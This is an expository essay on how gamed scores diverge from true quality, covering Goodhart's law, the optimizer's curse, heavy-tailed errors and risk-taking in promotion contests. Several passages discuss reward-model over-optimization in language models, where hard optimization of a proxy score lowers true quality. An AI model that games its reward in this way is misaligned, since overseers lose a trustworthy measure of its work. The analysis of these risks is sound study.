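# Modelling the gaming of measured quality: random noise, strategic response or worst-case manipulation

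## Scores, quality and the error between them

People, firms and computer systems game a measure when they raise their score without getting better at what the score is meant to track. Borrowers open and close accounts to raise their credit scores, and website owners rework their pages to climb the search rankings. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe both as instances of a general problem. A decision-maker has to treat people according to a characteristic she cannot observe, using only data produced by those same people, who know what the data are for. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have modelled this problem under different assumptions about why scores differ from the truth. These assumptions matter because a rule that works well against one kind of error can make another kind worse.

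The models share a simple frame. An evaluator sets a rule that turns scores into rewards, selection or approval. Agents, who may be persons, firms or systems, receive the scores and prefer a better outcome from the rule. Each agent has a quality, written q, which the evaluator cares about and cannot observe directly, and a score, written s, which she can observe. One equation links the two:

s = q + error

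When quality and score are on the same scale, the score equals the quality plus the error by definition. A model's substantive assumptions are all about the error.

In an example with invented numbers, a firm hires by a test of 100 questions, each with four possible answers. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and a blank scores zero. The firm wants to know each applicant's quality, meaning how well they would do the job, expressed here on the same scale as the test score. One applicant has a quality of 70 and a score of 74, but the firm sees only the score.

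An employer can use an applicant's score in three ways. It can set a starting salary that rises by a fixed sum for every point, rank the applicants and hire the top ten, or approve everybody who reaches a cutoff, say 73 points. The weight, b, is how much the outcome changes for the applicant when the score rises by one unit, and it differs sharply between these uses. Under the salary rule, b is the same for everybody. With a fixed cutoff, it is zero for an applicant on 50, who would still fail with 51, and very large for an applicant just short of 73. A ranking also creates a cutoff, but it depends on the rivals' scores, so nobody knows beforehand where it will fall.

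### Five ways to gain four points

The applicant may have gained her four extra points by luck, perhaps because the questions happened to cover the topics she knew best. Such luck is noise, meaning error whose distribution does not depend on the rule or on anyone's choice. On another morning she might have lost four points by chance.

Or she may have guessed. Suppose she had no idea about 24 of the questions. If she guessed at all of them, she would on average get six right and eighteen wrong, for a net gain of zero (6 − 18/3 = 0). This time she got nine right and fifteen wrong, which added 9 − 15/3 = 4 points. Such guessing is chosen risk, which spreads out an agent's possible scores without changing their average. It would not change her expected pay under the salary rule. Under a bar of 73, however, it gives her a chance of passing, whereas an applicant who scores 70 without guessing is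 sure to fail.

She may also have manipulated the score, raising it without improving her quality, usually by spending effort or money. Every applicant might have used the same popular book of test-taking tricks, which adds four points to anyone's score without improving their work. Or the tricks might come from a private coach, so that she gained four points while a richer applicant gained ten and a poorer one none. The applicants then differ in gaming ability, which is how far an agent raises its score for a given reward. An agent may raise its score further because manipulation takes it less effort or money, or because the reward matters more to it. Or the answers to one of the test's five parts might have leaked. Without the leak, she would have earned 14 points on each part. With it, she could get almost any score on that part, and she chose 18, enough to clear the bar without attracting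 notice.

Gaming is any action that raises an agent's expected reward without raising quality, so guessing, the book, the coach and the leak all count. Learning the trade is not gaming, even if the applicant does it only for the test, because it makes her better at the job. Real preparation usually mixes the two, but Frankel and Kartik assume that manipulation produces nothing the evaluator wants. This assumption keeps their mathematics clear but understates the value of much real coaching.

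### Three questions about the error

The models part ways over who produces the error, whether it changes when the rule changes, and whether more measurement averages it out.

Manipulation depends on how the firm uses the score. If it set the same test but promised to ignore the results, the luck of the questions would affect scores just as much, but nobody would pay a coach or steal the answers. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the amount an agent manipulates is proportional to the weight on the score, and with zero weight the agent takes what they call its natural action. This is a problem in practice because evaluators often calibrate a measure when the score carries no weight. For example, a firm may try out a new test on its current staff, with nothing at stake, and then apply the relationship it finds between scores and quality to applicants, who have a strong reason to game the test.

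Repeated testing also separates the cases. Suppose luck has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of six points on a single test, and the firm averages nine independent tests. The standard deviation of the average is two points, because averaging divides the spread by the square root of the number of tests. If a coach adds four points to each of the nine, however, the average is more precise but still four points too high. And if a fifth of all test papers leak, using fifty papers gives no more protection than using five.

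| Model of the error | Who produces it? | Does it change when the rule changes? | Does more measurement average it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Chance | No | Yes, if the errors are independent |
| Chosen risk | The agent, by choosing how widely its scores vary | Yes: a harder contest invites more risk | Only if the agent has to gamble afresh each time |
| Predictable manipulation | The agent, at a cost the evaluator knows | Yes: it grows with the weight on the score | No, but the evaluator can work out the amount and correct for it |
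| Manipulation that differs between agents | The agent, to a degree that depends on its hidden gaming ability | Yes: it grows with the weight on the score | No, if every measurement is open to the same gaming |
| Worst-case manipulation | An adversary who controls a share of the data | Yes: the adversary picks whatever values do most damage under the rule in force | No, if the adversary's share stays the same |

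Error from chosen risk does not always average out with more data. Guesses on separate test questions are independent, so their effects would cancel out over enough tests. But a fund manager who puts all his clients' money into one industry has made a single bet, and twelve good monthly returns in a row may all reflect it. More months of data then add much less information than they seem to.

An evaluator may adopt the worst-case model because she doesn't know how much effort or money manipulation takes, or which agents are good at it, and wants a rule whose errors stay within some limit whatever the agents do with the data they control. She need not believe that they are trying to wreck the test.

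### Goodhart's law and its variants

Discussions of gaming usually start from Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. The British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart described the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

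*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode reposted by a blog on central banking, describes how central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each bank picked the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for exactly those measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The account also describes the law as a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes Goodhart's remark, from an interview he gave for the book *Tickbox*, that he is better known for a throwaway line in a speech than for his more serious academic articles.

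The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the more familiar version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version includes a mechanism. The relationship between score and quality can collapse for several unrelated reasons, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four kinds.

In the regressional variant, the simplest of the four, Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise, so the error in s = q + error is random. An evaluator who picks the highest scores selects for both high quality and good luck, so the quality of those she picks tends to fall short of their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure.

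In the extremal variant, selection pushes cases into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The evaluator may have fitted a straight line to a curve, and the difference may be too small to notice until scores get very high. Or the relationship may change outright past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. A hiring test might fail in the same way if the firm had only employed people who scored between 40 and 80, and now hired someone who scored 98.

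The causal variant arises when the evaluator's own action breaks the link. Suppose students who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, partly because of general test-taking skills. If a teacher then trains the whole class in those skills, the correlation between the results is likely to fall, making one test a poorer guide to the other. This can happen even though nobody has cheated and the students may be better off.

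Only the adversarial variant involves agents with goals of their own. Sometimes they know how the evaluator will use the measure and act in advance to exploit it. In other cases the evaluator's reward creates the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant's example, which they call a supposed one, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

Noise corresponds to the regressional variant, and chosen risk and the three kinds of manipulation all belong to the adversarial one. The fit is imperfect because in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme adversarial agents can do damage through any of the other mechanisms. For example, the applicant who guesses at 24 questions acts on her own motives, but she does so by adding to the randomness that makes high scores misleading. The extremal variant and the evaluator's own causal mistakes fall mostly outside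 the five models. A theory of incentives can explain little about a broken wind gauge, because the gauge has no motives.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures, but their categories do not determine how an evaluator should respond. The book of tricks, the private coach and the leaked answers are all adversarial, yet they call for different responses. If everybody gains the same four points from the book, the firm can take four points off every score, or move the bar from 73 to 77, and lose no information. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows how an evaluator who knows the costs of manipulation can predict it and undo it in this way, although the agents still bear those costs. The coach's clients gain unequal amounts that the firm cannot see, so no single correction works, and Frankel and Kartik advise putting less weight on the score in such cases.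 With the leak, a sensible firm might replace the sum of the five parts with a summary that one corrupt part cannot move very far. No evaluator can avoid the regressional variant, but she can allow for luck by moving each estimate of quality from the raw score toward the average.

The best promotion standard can depend on whether workers control the error in their measured performance. Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, and Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, both model a firm that wants to promote able workers but sees only their performance, which is ability plus an error that averages zero. In Lazear's model, the error is luck. Workers who clear the bar have on average been lucky as well as able, and their luck does not last. The firm should therefore set the bar higher than it would if performance showed ability exactly, at least in the usual case where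 fewer than half the workers suit the higher job. In Fang and Noe's model, workers choose how much their performance depends on luck. A demanding standard leads them to gamble, which weakens the connection between performance and ability. The firm can then do better with a lower bar, even though it will knowingly promote some people who do not deserve it.

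## Error as random noise

An evaluator whose scores contain only random error, like the firm in Lazear's model, can work out the expected quality of a candidate with any given score. Under the usual assumptions, she can also set the cutoff as high as she likes without lowering the expected quality of those she selects.

### Shrinking a score toward the average

Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the score adds normal noise with a mean of zero, independent of quality. The expected quality of an agent with score s is then

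E[q | s] = mean + k × (s − mean), where k = var(q) / (var(q) + var(noise))

Here "mean" is the average quality in the pool and "var" is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Because k lies between zero and one, the formula moves each estimate from the raw score toward the average, an adjustment called shrinkage.

Because noise is independent of quality, the covariance of quality and score is var(q), and the variance of the score is var(q) + var(noise). Subtracting k × (s − mean) from the amount by which quality exceeds the mean leaves a remainder whose covariance with the score is var(q) − k × var(s), which is zero because k = var(q) / var(s). When variables are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score, which gives the formula.

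With a mean of zero and both variances equal to one, k is 0.5, and an agent who scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Quality and noise have the same distribution here, so on average each accounts for half of the score. The estimate is rough because the agent's quality has a standard deviation of about 0.7 around 1.5.

More testing reduces the shrinkage. The average of four independent tests has a noise variance of 1/4, which raises k from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so an average score of 3 now implies an expected quality of 2.4. The evaluator can also estimate k without observing quality, by testing the same people twice. If the noise is independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals k.

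In this model, each extra point of score raises expected quality by the same amount, whether the score is 3 or 30. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post on the mathematics of selecting by an imperfect measure, presents this as the standard objection to a pessimistic reading of Goodhart's law. Choosing the top 1% by score is less effective than choosing the top 1% by quality, but it is still better than choosing the top 2% by score, so the evaluator never reaches a point where she should stop selecting more strictly.

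### The optimizer's curse

A decision-maker can overestimate the option she chooses even when each of her estimates is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision-makers who estimate the value of several options, pick the highest estimate and take it at face value. If 100 options are equally good and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will typically be about 2.5 too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures of 0.85 for three options and about 2 for 30.

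Real differences between the options weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values of three options lie one noise standard deviation apart, the evaluator picks the best one 73% of the time. The 2006 paper put her expected disappointment at 0.22. In a *Correction*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced this figure to an error in their simulation and raised it to 0.54. The disappointment is close to zero, at 0.07, only when the options are three standard deviations apart.

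Making many decisions does not remove the bias either. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that shares the paper's title, considers someone who faces a series of separate choices between two options and wants to know the value of the whole plan. If the options in each pair are equally good, the better-looking one will seem 0.56 standard deviations better than it is. Because the bias is always upward, the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The post notes that the choices may be sensible even though the estimate of what they will yield is too high.

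Shrinkage corrects this estimate. The evaluator chooses using only the scores, so if her estimate already makes full use of them, knowing which option she chose adds no information about its quality. If 100 options are equally good, var(q) and k are both zero, and the shrunk estimate of the winner is the average. If quality and noise both have a variance of one, the top score out of 100 averages about 3.5, while the shrunk estimate and the winner's quality both average about 1.8. This depends on the evaluator having the right value for var(q). If she thinks the options differ more than they do, she will shrink too little and still be disappointed.

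When the noise variance is the same for everyone, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their order, so the evaluator can still rank by raw score. Unequal noise can reverse the order. If quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a score of 3 with a noise variance of 1 implies an expected quality of 1.5, while a score of 4 with a noise variance of 4 implies only 0.8.

The problem is worse if she cannot tell reliable scores from unreliable ones. Suppose half the scores have a noise variance of 1 and the other half 24. A score of 2 could easily be reliable, so expected quality is about 0.6. A score of 5 almost certainly comes from the unreliable half, so expected quality drops to about 0.2. Denrell and Liu (2012) make this point in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

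### Errors with heavy tails

The last example shows how much the model's good results depend on normal noise. The shape of the noise distribution matters even in small samples. Suppose applicants may sit a test twice and report only the better score, and the evaluator knows this. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show that the best of several results is more informative than a single random result when the noise is normal, but less informative when it is exponential. With two sittings, the variance of the error in the reported score falls from 1 to 0.68 with normal noise and rises from 1 to 1.25 with exponential noise.

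The tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare, matters most to an evaluator who selects only the very highest scores. If errors are normally distributed, fewer than 1% of those that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. A heavy-tailed distribution has a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, more than half of the errors that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five.

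*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about training language models, but two of its theorems cover an evaluator who accepts everyone above a threshold. Both theorems require the error to be independent of quality and average quality to be finite.

- **Thin-tailed error.** The ratio P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) tends to zero as t grows, and quality has no upper limit. As the bar rises, the expected quality of those who pass then grows without limit, however thin the tail of quality is.
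- **Heavy-tailed error.** The error is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high value twice as often as a single error does. (A huge total then nearly always comes from one huge error.) Quality must also have a sufficiently thinner tail: for some p > 1, t^p × P(q > t) / P(error > t) tends to zero. As the bar rises, the expected quality of those who pass then returns to the average of the whole pool.

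Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome catastrophic, although the evaluator ends up no worse off than if she had chosen at random.

The table compares the two cases for a pool whose quality is normal with mean zero and variance one. The error is either normal or a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have variance one as well. For normal quality and any independent error, the expected quality of those who pass equals the density of scores at the bar divided by the share of scores above it.

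| Lowest passing score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |

Across the whole pool, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 in both cases, and the two errors give almost the same result at a cutoff of 2. But with the heavy-tailed error, the expected quality of those above the cutoff peaks at 1.4 when the cutoff is about 2.5, and about 3% of the pool scores above that. An evaluator with only a few places to fill would do better to choose at random from that 3% than to take the highest scorers.

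With this t-distribution, averaging four independent tests cuts the chance of a very large error by a factor of about 16, but the tail keeps its shape, so a high enough bar will still select mostly for error. Repeated selection may not solve the problem either if luck persists. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) models agents whose performance in each period is skill plus noise. When the noise has a long tail and carries over from one period to the next, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first but eventually falls.

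### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) looks at the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers only. It calls Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong when it turns negative, so that further selection does harm.

An exponential error produces the weak form if quality has a ceiling. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential with an average of 0.1. The expected quality of those selected is then 0.9, whether we take the top 10%, 1% or 0.001% by score. Whatever level we choose, exponential errors above it exceed it by 0.1 on average. Once the cutoff is above 1, those who pass therefore clear it by 0.1 on average whatever their quality, so the size of the margin gives no information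 about quality.

The strong form appears if the error follows a power law, meaning that its density is inversely proportional to a fixed power of its size. Errors above a high level then tend to exceed it by a lot, and by more as the level rises. Suppose that the power is 4 and the bar for passing is 3. An agent of quality 1 needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and such agents score 4 on average when they pass. An agent of quality 0 needs an error of at least 3, and the average score of those that pass is 4.5. Few agents of either kind pass, but the worse ones that do have higher scores on average.

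El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from cases where quality has a ceiling and the error does not. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.9 in the whole pool, the evaluator should take at least the top 49%. To take the top 1% safely, she would need a correlation of 0.99995. This advice is much too strict as a general rule. In their own example where quality and error both follow power laws, the harm sets in only at much stricter selection, and with normal noise it never sets in.

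A falling correlation among top scorers can also look worse than it is. With normal noise, the correlation falls toward zero very slowly as the bar rises, because the scores of those who pass bunch just above it, but their expected quality keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore calls this case benign. It calls a case "weak" if expected quality gets stuck below its maximum, and "strong" if expected quality falls to its minimum. By these definitions, a return to the pool average is only a weak failure, even if the correlation turned negative along the way.

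### Errors that depend on quality

If the error is independent of quality, whatever the tails of the two distributions, selecting by a minimum score does no worse on average than choosing at random. A better agent needs a smaller error in its favour to reach the minimum, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes this result as an exercise, with a warning that it fails without independence.

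Kwa and colleagues give a simple example of error that depends on quality. Quality is normal with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Agents with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal noise with a variance of 4, and everybody else is measured exactly. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a thin tail, yet the expected quality of those who pass stops growing as the bar rises, because among agents who pass a high bar, middling ones with large positive errors far outnumber excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but it should be 1, since the middling agents closest to 1 need the smallest errors to pass. A small change makes the outcome worse than chance. If the noisy agents are those with a quality between −2 and −1, a very high bar admits almost only agents with a quality close to −1.

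In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heavier for worse agents, and quality has no lower limit. As the bar rises, the expected quality of the agents who clear it falls without limit. An evaluator who checked the error only for bias and unequal variance would not detect the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop independence in two more cases. When quality and error are jointly normal with covariance c, the shrinkage factor becomes

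k = (var(q) + c) / (var(q) + var(error) + 2c)

With a quality variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, k is 0.8 if c is zero, about 0.71 if c is 1, and exactly 1 if c is −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are thin. But they assume that quality varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive k. If quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and c is −1.5, then k is −0.25, so a higher score means lower expected quality.

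In the heavy-tailed case, low quality goes together with large errors, and expected quality falls to zero, the lowest possible value, as the bar rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. A larger tail parameter means that large errors are rarer, yet doubling a high bar divides expected quality by 4 when the parameter is 3 and by 16 when it is 5. An evaluator therefore cannot judge the danger to quality from the error's tail alone.

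Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs trained to predict how highly people would rate a text. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which suggests thin-tailed errors, though one result was ambiguous. Yet other researchers had earlier found that selecting texts too hard by the scores of small reward models lowered the texts' true quality. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains the discrepancy, but allow that a better search might find heavier tails.

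Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the strong form is the plausible default for AI systems trained hard on an imperfect objective, because the conditions for a better outcome are narrow. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems do not support the claim about the default, because they describe what follows from a given distribution and do not show how common that distribution is. The claim about the breaking point is more convincing, since the two errors in the table are nearly impossible to tell apart at a bar of 2 and an evaluator has very few high scores from which to learn about the tail.

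### Errors that respond to the rule

In all these results, the evaluator raises the threshold while the pool stays the same. Even the versions without independence keep the relation between quality and error fixed. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they did not consider adversarial players.

This assumption is easy to miss because the average error of the selected agents does change with the rule. In the table's normal case, it is 1.32 among agents who clear a bar of 2 and 2.21 among those who clear a bar of 4. The average rises because the higher bar selects luckier agents. Nobody has reacted to the bar, and the average error in the whole pool is zero in both cases.

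If applicants respond to the new bar by taking more risk or getting more coaching, the pool changes and the old value of k no longer applies. No choice of tail or covariance can represent this, because the error distribution would have to depend on the rule.

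## Noise that agents choose by taking risks

In Fang and Noe's promotion contest, the agents choose the error themselves, so it depends on the rule. A fixed number of agents compete for a fixed number of places, which go to those with the highest scores. Each agent is strong or weak, and knows its own type but not its rivals'. The evaluator knows only how common strong agents are. She wants to fill the places with strong agents, while each agent only wants a place.

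An agent that takes no risk scores exactly its own mean, which is higher for stronger agents. It may instead choose any distribution of scores with the same mean and no score below zero. Taking risks carries no separate penalty, but because the mean is fixed, a chance of a very high score requires a chance of a low one. When there are few places, the risk is often worth taking, because an agent that narrowly misses a place gets no more than one that scores zero.

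In a contest with 1,000 entrants and ten places, suppose that 10% of agents are strong, with a mean score of 2, and the rest are weak, with a mean score of 1. If nobody took risks, the roughly 100 strong entrants would all score 2, everyone else would score 1, and all ten winners would almost certainly be strong.

### How weak agents copy strong ones

A weak agent that plays safe in this contest has practically no chance. But it can copy a strong agent half the time, drawing its score from whatever distribution the strong agents use with probability 1/2 and scoring zero otherwise. Its average is then ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, as the rules require. In general, a weak agent can copy with probability (weak mean)/(strong mean), so its chance of winning is at least that fraction of a strong agent's chance.

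If all 900 weak agents do this, about 450 of them will have scores that look just like those of the 100 strong agents. The evaluator cannot tell them apart, so only 100/550, or about 18%, of her winners are strong. Fang and Noe's general formula gives the same figure. If θ is the share of strong agents and r is the strong mean divided by the weak mean, then

share of winners who are strong = θr / (θr + 1 − θ) = 0.2 / 1.1 ≈ 18%

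Strong agents gamble too, because if they all scored exactly 2, any agent could get ahead of them by aiming slightly higher, and the others would then have to aim higher still. This escalation stops only when every extra point of score adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so that no fair gamble beats any other. In the example, the entrants' scores total 1,100 points on average and there are ten places, so each point adds 1/110 to the chance of a place. Only a score of 110 makes a place certain, and even some weak agents aim that high. On average, a strong agent wins with probability 2/110 and a weak one with probability 1/110, the same ratio as under simple copying.

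Fang and Noe call this outcome a challenge equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The alternative is a concession equilibrium, in which weak agents gamble only against one another and every strong agent outscores every weak one. Weak agents accept this if enough places are left for them. With twelve entrants for the ten places, a weak agent that concedes has an 81% chance of a place. Copying a strong agent would give it only a 50% chance, because the copy succeeds half the time and strong agents nearly always win a place.

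### Larger pools

The chance of winning by conceding falls as more agents enter. For ten places, it is just over 50% with 18 entrants and 47% with 19, so the contest switches to a challenge equilibrium when the nineteenth agent enters. The evaluator gets an average of 1.8 strong winners with 18 entrants and 1.82 with 19, and the average is still 1.82 with a thousand.

Fang and Noe cite Ryvkin's *The selection efficiency of tournaments* (2010), which showed that adding contestants always raises the winner's expected ability if performance is ability plus independent noise. If the agents in our example could not choose their risks, and each score had normal noise with a standard deviation of one, about 56% of the ten winners would be strong in a pool of 1,000, and about 74% in a pool of 10,000. When the agents choose their risks, the share is 18% in both pools.

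A larger pool can even do harm if the newcomers are less promising on average. Suppose a firm has 100 internal candidates for ten places. Half are strong, and the means are again 2 for strong candidates and 1 for the others. By the formula, two-thirds of the winners will be strong. If the firm also admits 900 outsiders, of whom 10% are strong, it gains 90 strong candidates, but the share of strong candidates in the pool falls from 50% to 14%, and their share of the places falls from 67% to 25%. Without risk-taking, nearly all the winners would be strong in either case.

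### Looser quotas and lotteries

When agents choose their own risk, Fang and Noe's evaluator may lower her standard, unlike Lazear's firm, which raises its standard in response to luck. In their main example, eight agents compete, and each is equally likely to be strong, again with a mean of 2, or weak, with a mean of 1. The evaluator gains one point for each strong agent she selects and loses one for each weak agent she selects.

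| Number of places | Expected gain without risk-taking | Expected gain with risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.91 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.63 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Four places are best when agents cannot take risks, even if every agent's score has normal noise that it cannot control. But when agents can gamble, the evaluator should offer six. With five places or fewer, the weak agents challenge the strong ones, while with six they concede. The sixth place will go to a weak agent about 85% of the time, but offering it makes the scores for the other five much more informative.

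This only works if the evaluator can commit to the announced number of places. Once the scores are in, she would like to withdraw the sixth place, and agents who expected her to do so would gamble as if there were five. Fang and Noe think this commitment is realistic because outsiders can easily count how many people a firm promotes.

They suggest that lax standards in real organizations may have this purpose, and cite a finding that mutual funds replace only 14% of the managers in the lowest tenth by performance. This figure is consistent with their theory, but funds might also keep these managers because they are slow to act or know that one year's results are mostly luck.

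A looser quota does not help when strong agents are rare. In the contest with 1,000 entrants, the evaluator would have to offer about 550 places before the weak agents conceded, and about 450 of those places would go to weak agents. If a weak winner harms her as much as a strong one benefits her, she does best to offer no places, whereas without risk-taking she would offer about 100. Fang and Noe show that this result holds for a pool of any size whenever r is no greater than (1 − θ)/θ, which is 9 in this example. A contest among risk-takers is therefore a poor way to find a few strong agents in a large, mostly weak pool.

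An evaluator who cannot change the number of places can still reduce the gambling, for example by approving the top 500 of the 1,000 entrants and then drawing ten of them by lot. The score that guarantees approval is then only 2.2, compared with the 110 that guaranteed a place before, so agents take much smaller risks. The lottery does not change the quality of selection, since 18% of the winners are still strong. It is useful if the risks themselves are harmful, as they may be when the agents are fund managers investing other people's savings.

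### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's least realistic assumption is that agents can take unlimited risks without penalty. Nobody whose average score is 1 could score 110 on a real test. Fang and Noe show, however, that the result does not depend on such extreme scores. If the evaluator caps scores at 2, strong agents score 2 every time, weak agents score 2 half the time, and a random tie-break again gives strong agents 18% of the places.

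It matters more whether weak agents can reach the strong agents' level at all, and how much their average score falls when they try. A slow runner cannot win a sprint by taking risks. Gambling also often lowers the average, as when a student skips half the syllabus in the hope that the exam covers the other half. Suppose that scores are capped at 2 and that gambling halves a weak agent's mean score. The agent can then score 2 only a quarter of the time, and the strong agents' share of the places rises from 18% to 31%.

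Several rounds of testing can also expose copying. In a challenge equilibrium, each round doubles the odds that a surviving agent is strong, because strong agents are twice as likely to get through. If the evaluator cuts the field from 1,000 to 300, then to 100, 30 and finally 10, the odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, and 64% of the winners are strong. But the later rounds add nothing if one lucky choice, such as an interview style that happens to appeal to the evaluator, gets an agent through all four.

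Real agents also have more than two levels of ability. With a continuous range of ability, more and more agents would start to gamble as the pool grew, with no sudden switch at the nineteenth entrant. The limit on what a large pool can achieve would remain, but it would be less severe for exceptional talent. In a crowded contest, an agent's chance of winning is proportional to its mean, so an agent with a mean of 20 would be twenty times as likely to win as one with a mean of 1.

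A policy can also change who applies. A college that admits by lottery from the top half of its applicants gives weak applicants a better chance of admission and strong applicants a worse one. The lottery is harmless only if the pool of applicants stays the same. If the changed odds reduce the share of strong applicants from 10% to 5%, their share of the places falls from 18% to less than 10%.

An application cost can have the opposite effect. Suppose that applying costs each agent 7% of the value of a place. If only the 100 strong agents apply, each has a 10% chance of one of the ten places, so applying is worthwhile. A weak agent who joined them would have only a 5% chance and so would lose on average. The cost keeps the weak agents out even though the evaluator cannot identify them, provided everyone values a place equally and can afford to apply.

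Fang and Noe tested two other assumptions themselves. First, they let the evaluator fill the places however she liked after seeing the scores. The contest still has an equilibrium in which a higher score is never a worse sign of ability, so she has no reason to pass over the top scorers. Second, they let agents raise their means through effort. If strong agents can reach any given mean with half the effort, and the effort required rises with the square of the mean, then r is 2 in a challenge equilibrium, as before. If it rises with the cube, r is only 1.41, and the strong agents' share of the places in our example falls to 14%. In both cases, r is independent of the number of entrants and places, so the advice about pools and quotas still applies.

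### A laboratory test of risk-taking

In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested whether people gamble as such models predict. They gave 336 students at Wuhan University 100 markers each to place on the whole numbers from 0 to 50. Each marker gave a 1% chance of scoring the number it was on. The markers' numbers could add up to no more than 900, so the average score could not exceed 9. A cautious student could put all the markers on 9, and a bold one could put a few on 36 and most on 0.

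A computer then drew a score from each student's distribution and awarded prizes by rank within the group. The students played 20 rounds in the same group and saw one another's scores but not the distributions behind them. The experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random. Each student faced one of seven prize schedules.

| Prizes, from lowest to highest rank | Predicted standard deviation of scores | Observed standard deviation |
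|---|---|---|
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 10, 370 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

In the five four-player contests, players took more risk as prizes became more concentrated at the top, as predicted, although two of the differences between neighbouring prize schedules were not statistically significant. Adding two rivals to a two-person contest with a single top prize raised the standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2. This supports the central premise of Fang and Noe's contest, that agents take more risk when places are scarcer.

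The students' strategies matched the theory less well in their details. With one large prize for four players, the best strategy is lopsided, with many low scores and a few very high ones. The students' distributions were lopsided in the same way, but much less than predicted. The theory also predicts more spread with three winners out of six than with one out of two, because scores should cluster away from the middle. Fang and colleagues saw slightly more clustering but no increase in spread. Zero was the most common choice in both of these contests, with more than a sixth of all the markers, so the students were willing to risk scoring nothing for a better chance of winning.

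All the students had the same budget, so the experiment could not show whether weak agents displace strong ones. The students could also build almost any distribution on a screen. Few job applicants can control the distribution of their outcomes so finely, and the experiment provides no evidence about how much control they have.

### When the evaluator benefits from risk

Economists have usually assumed that luck weakens the incentive to work, since effort then has less influence on who wins. This need not be true if agents can choose their luck. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2022), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, analysed contests for a single prize in which equally able agents choose both how much effort to make and what fair gamble to add to it. Without gambling, each agent has to vary its effort at random, because rivals could narrowly outdo any predictable effort. This variation is wasteful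 when each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. Gambling makes results unpredictable without this waste, so agents can keep their effort steady.

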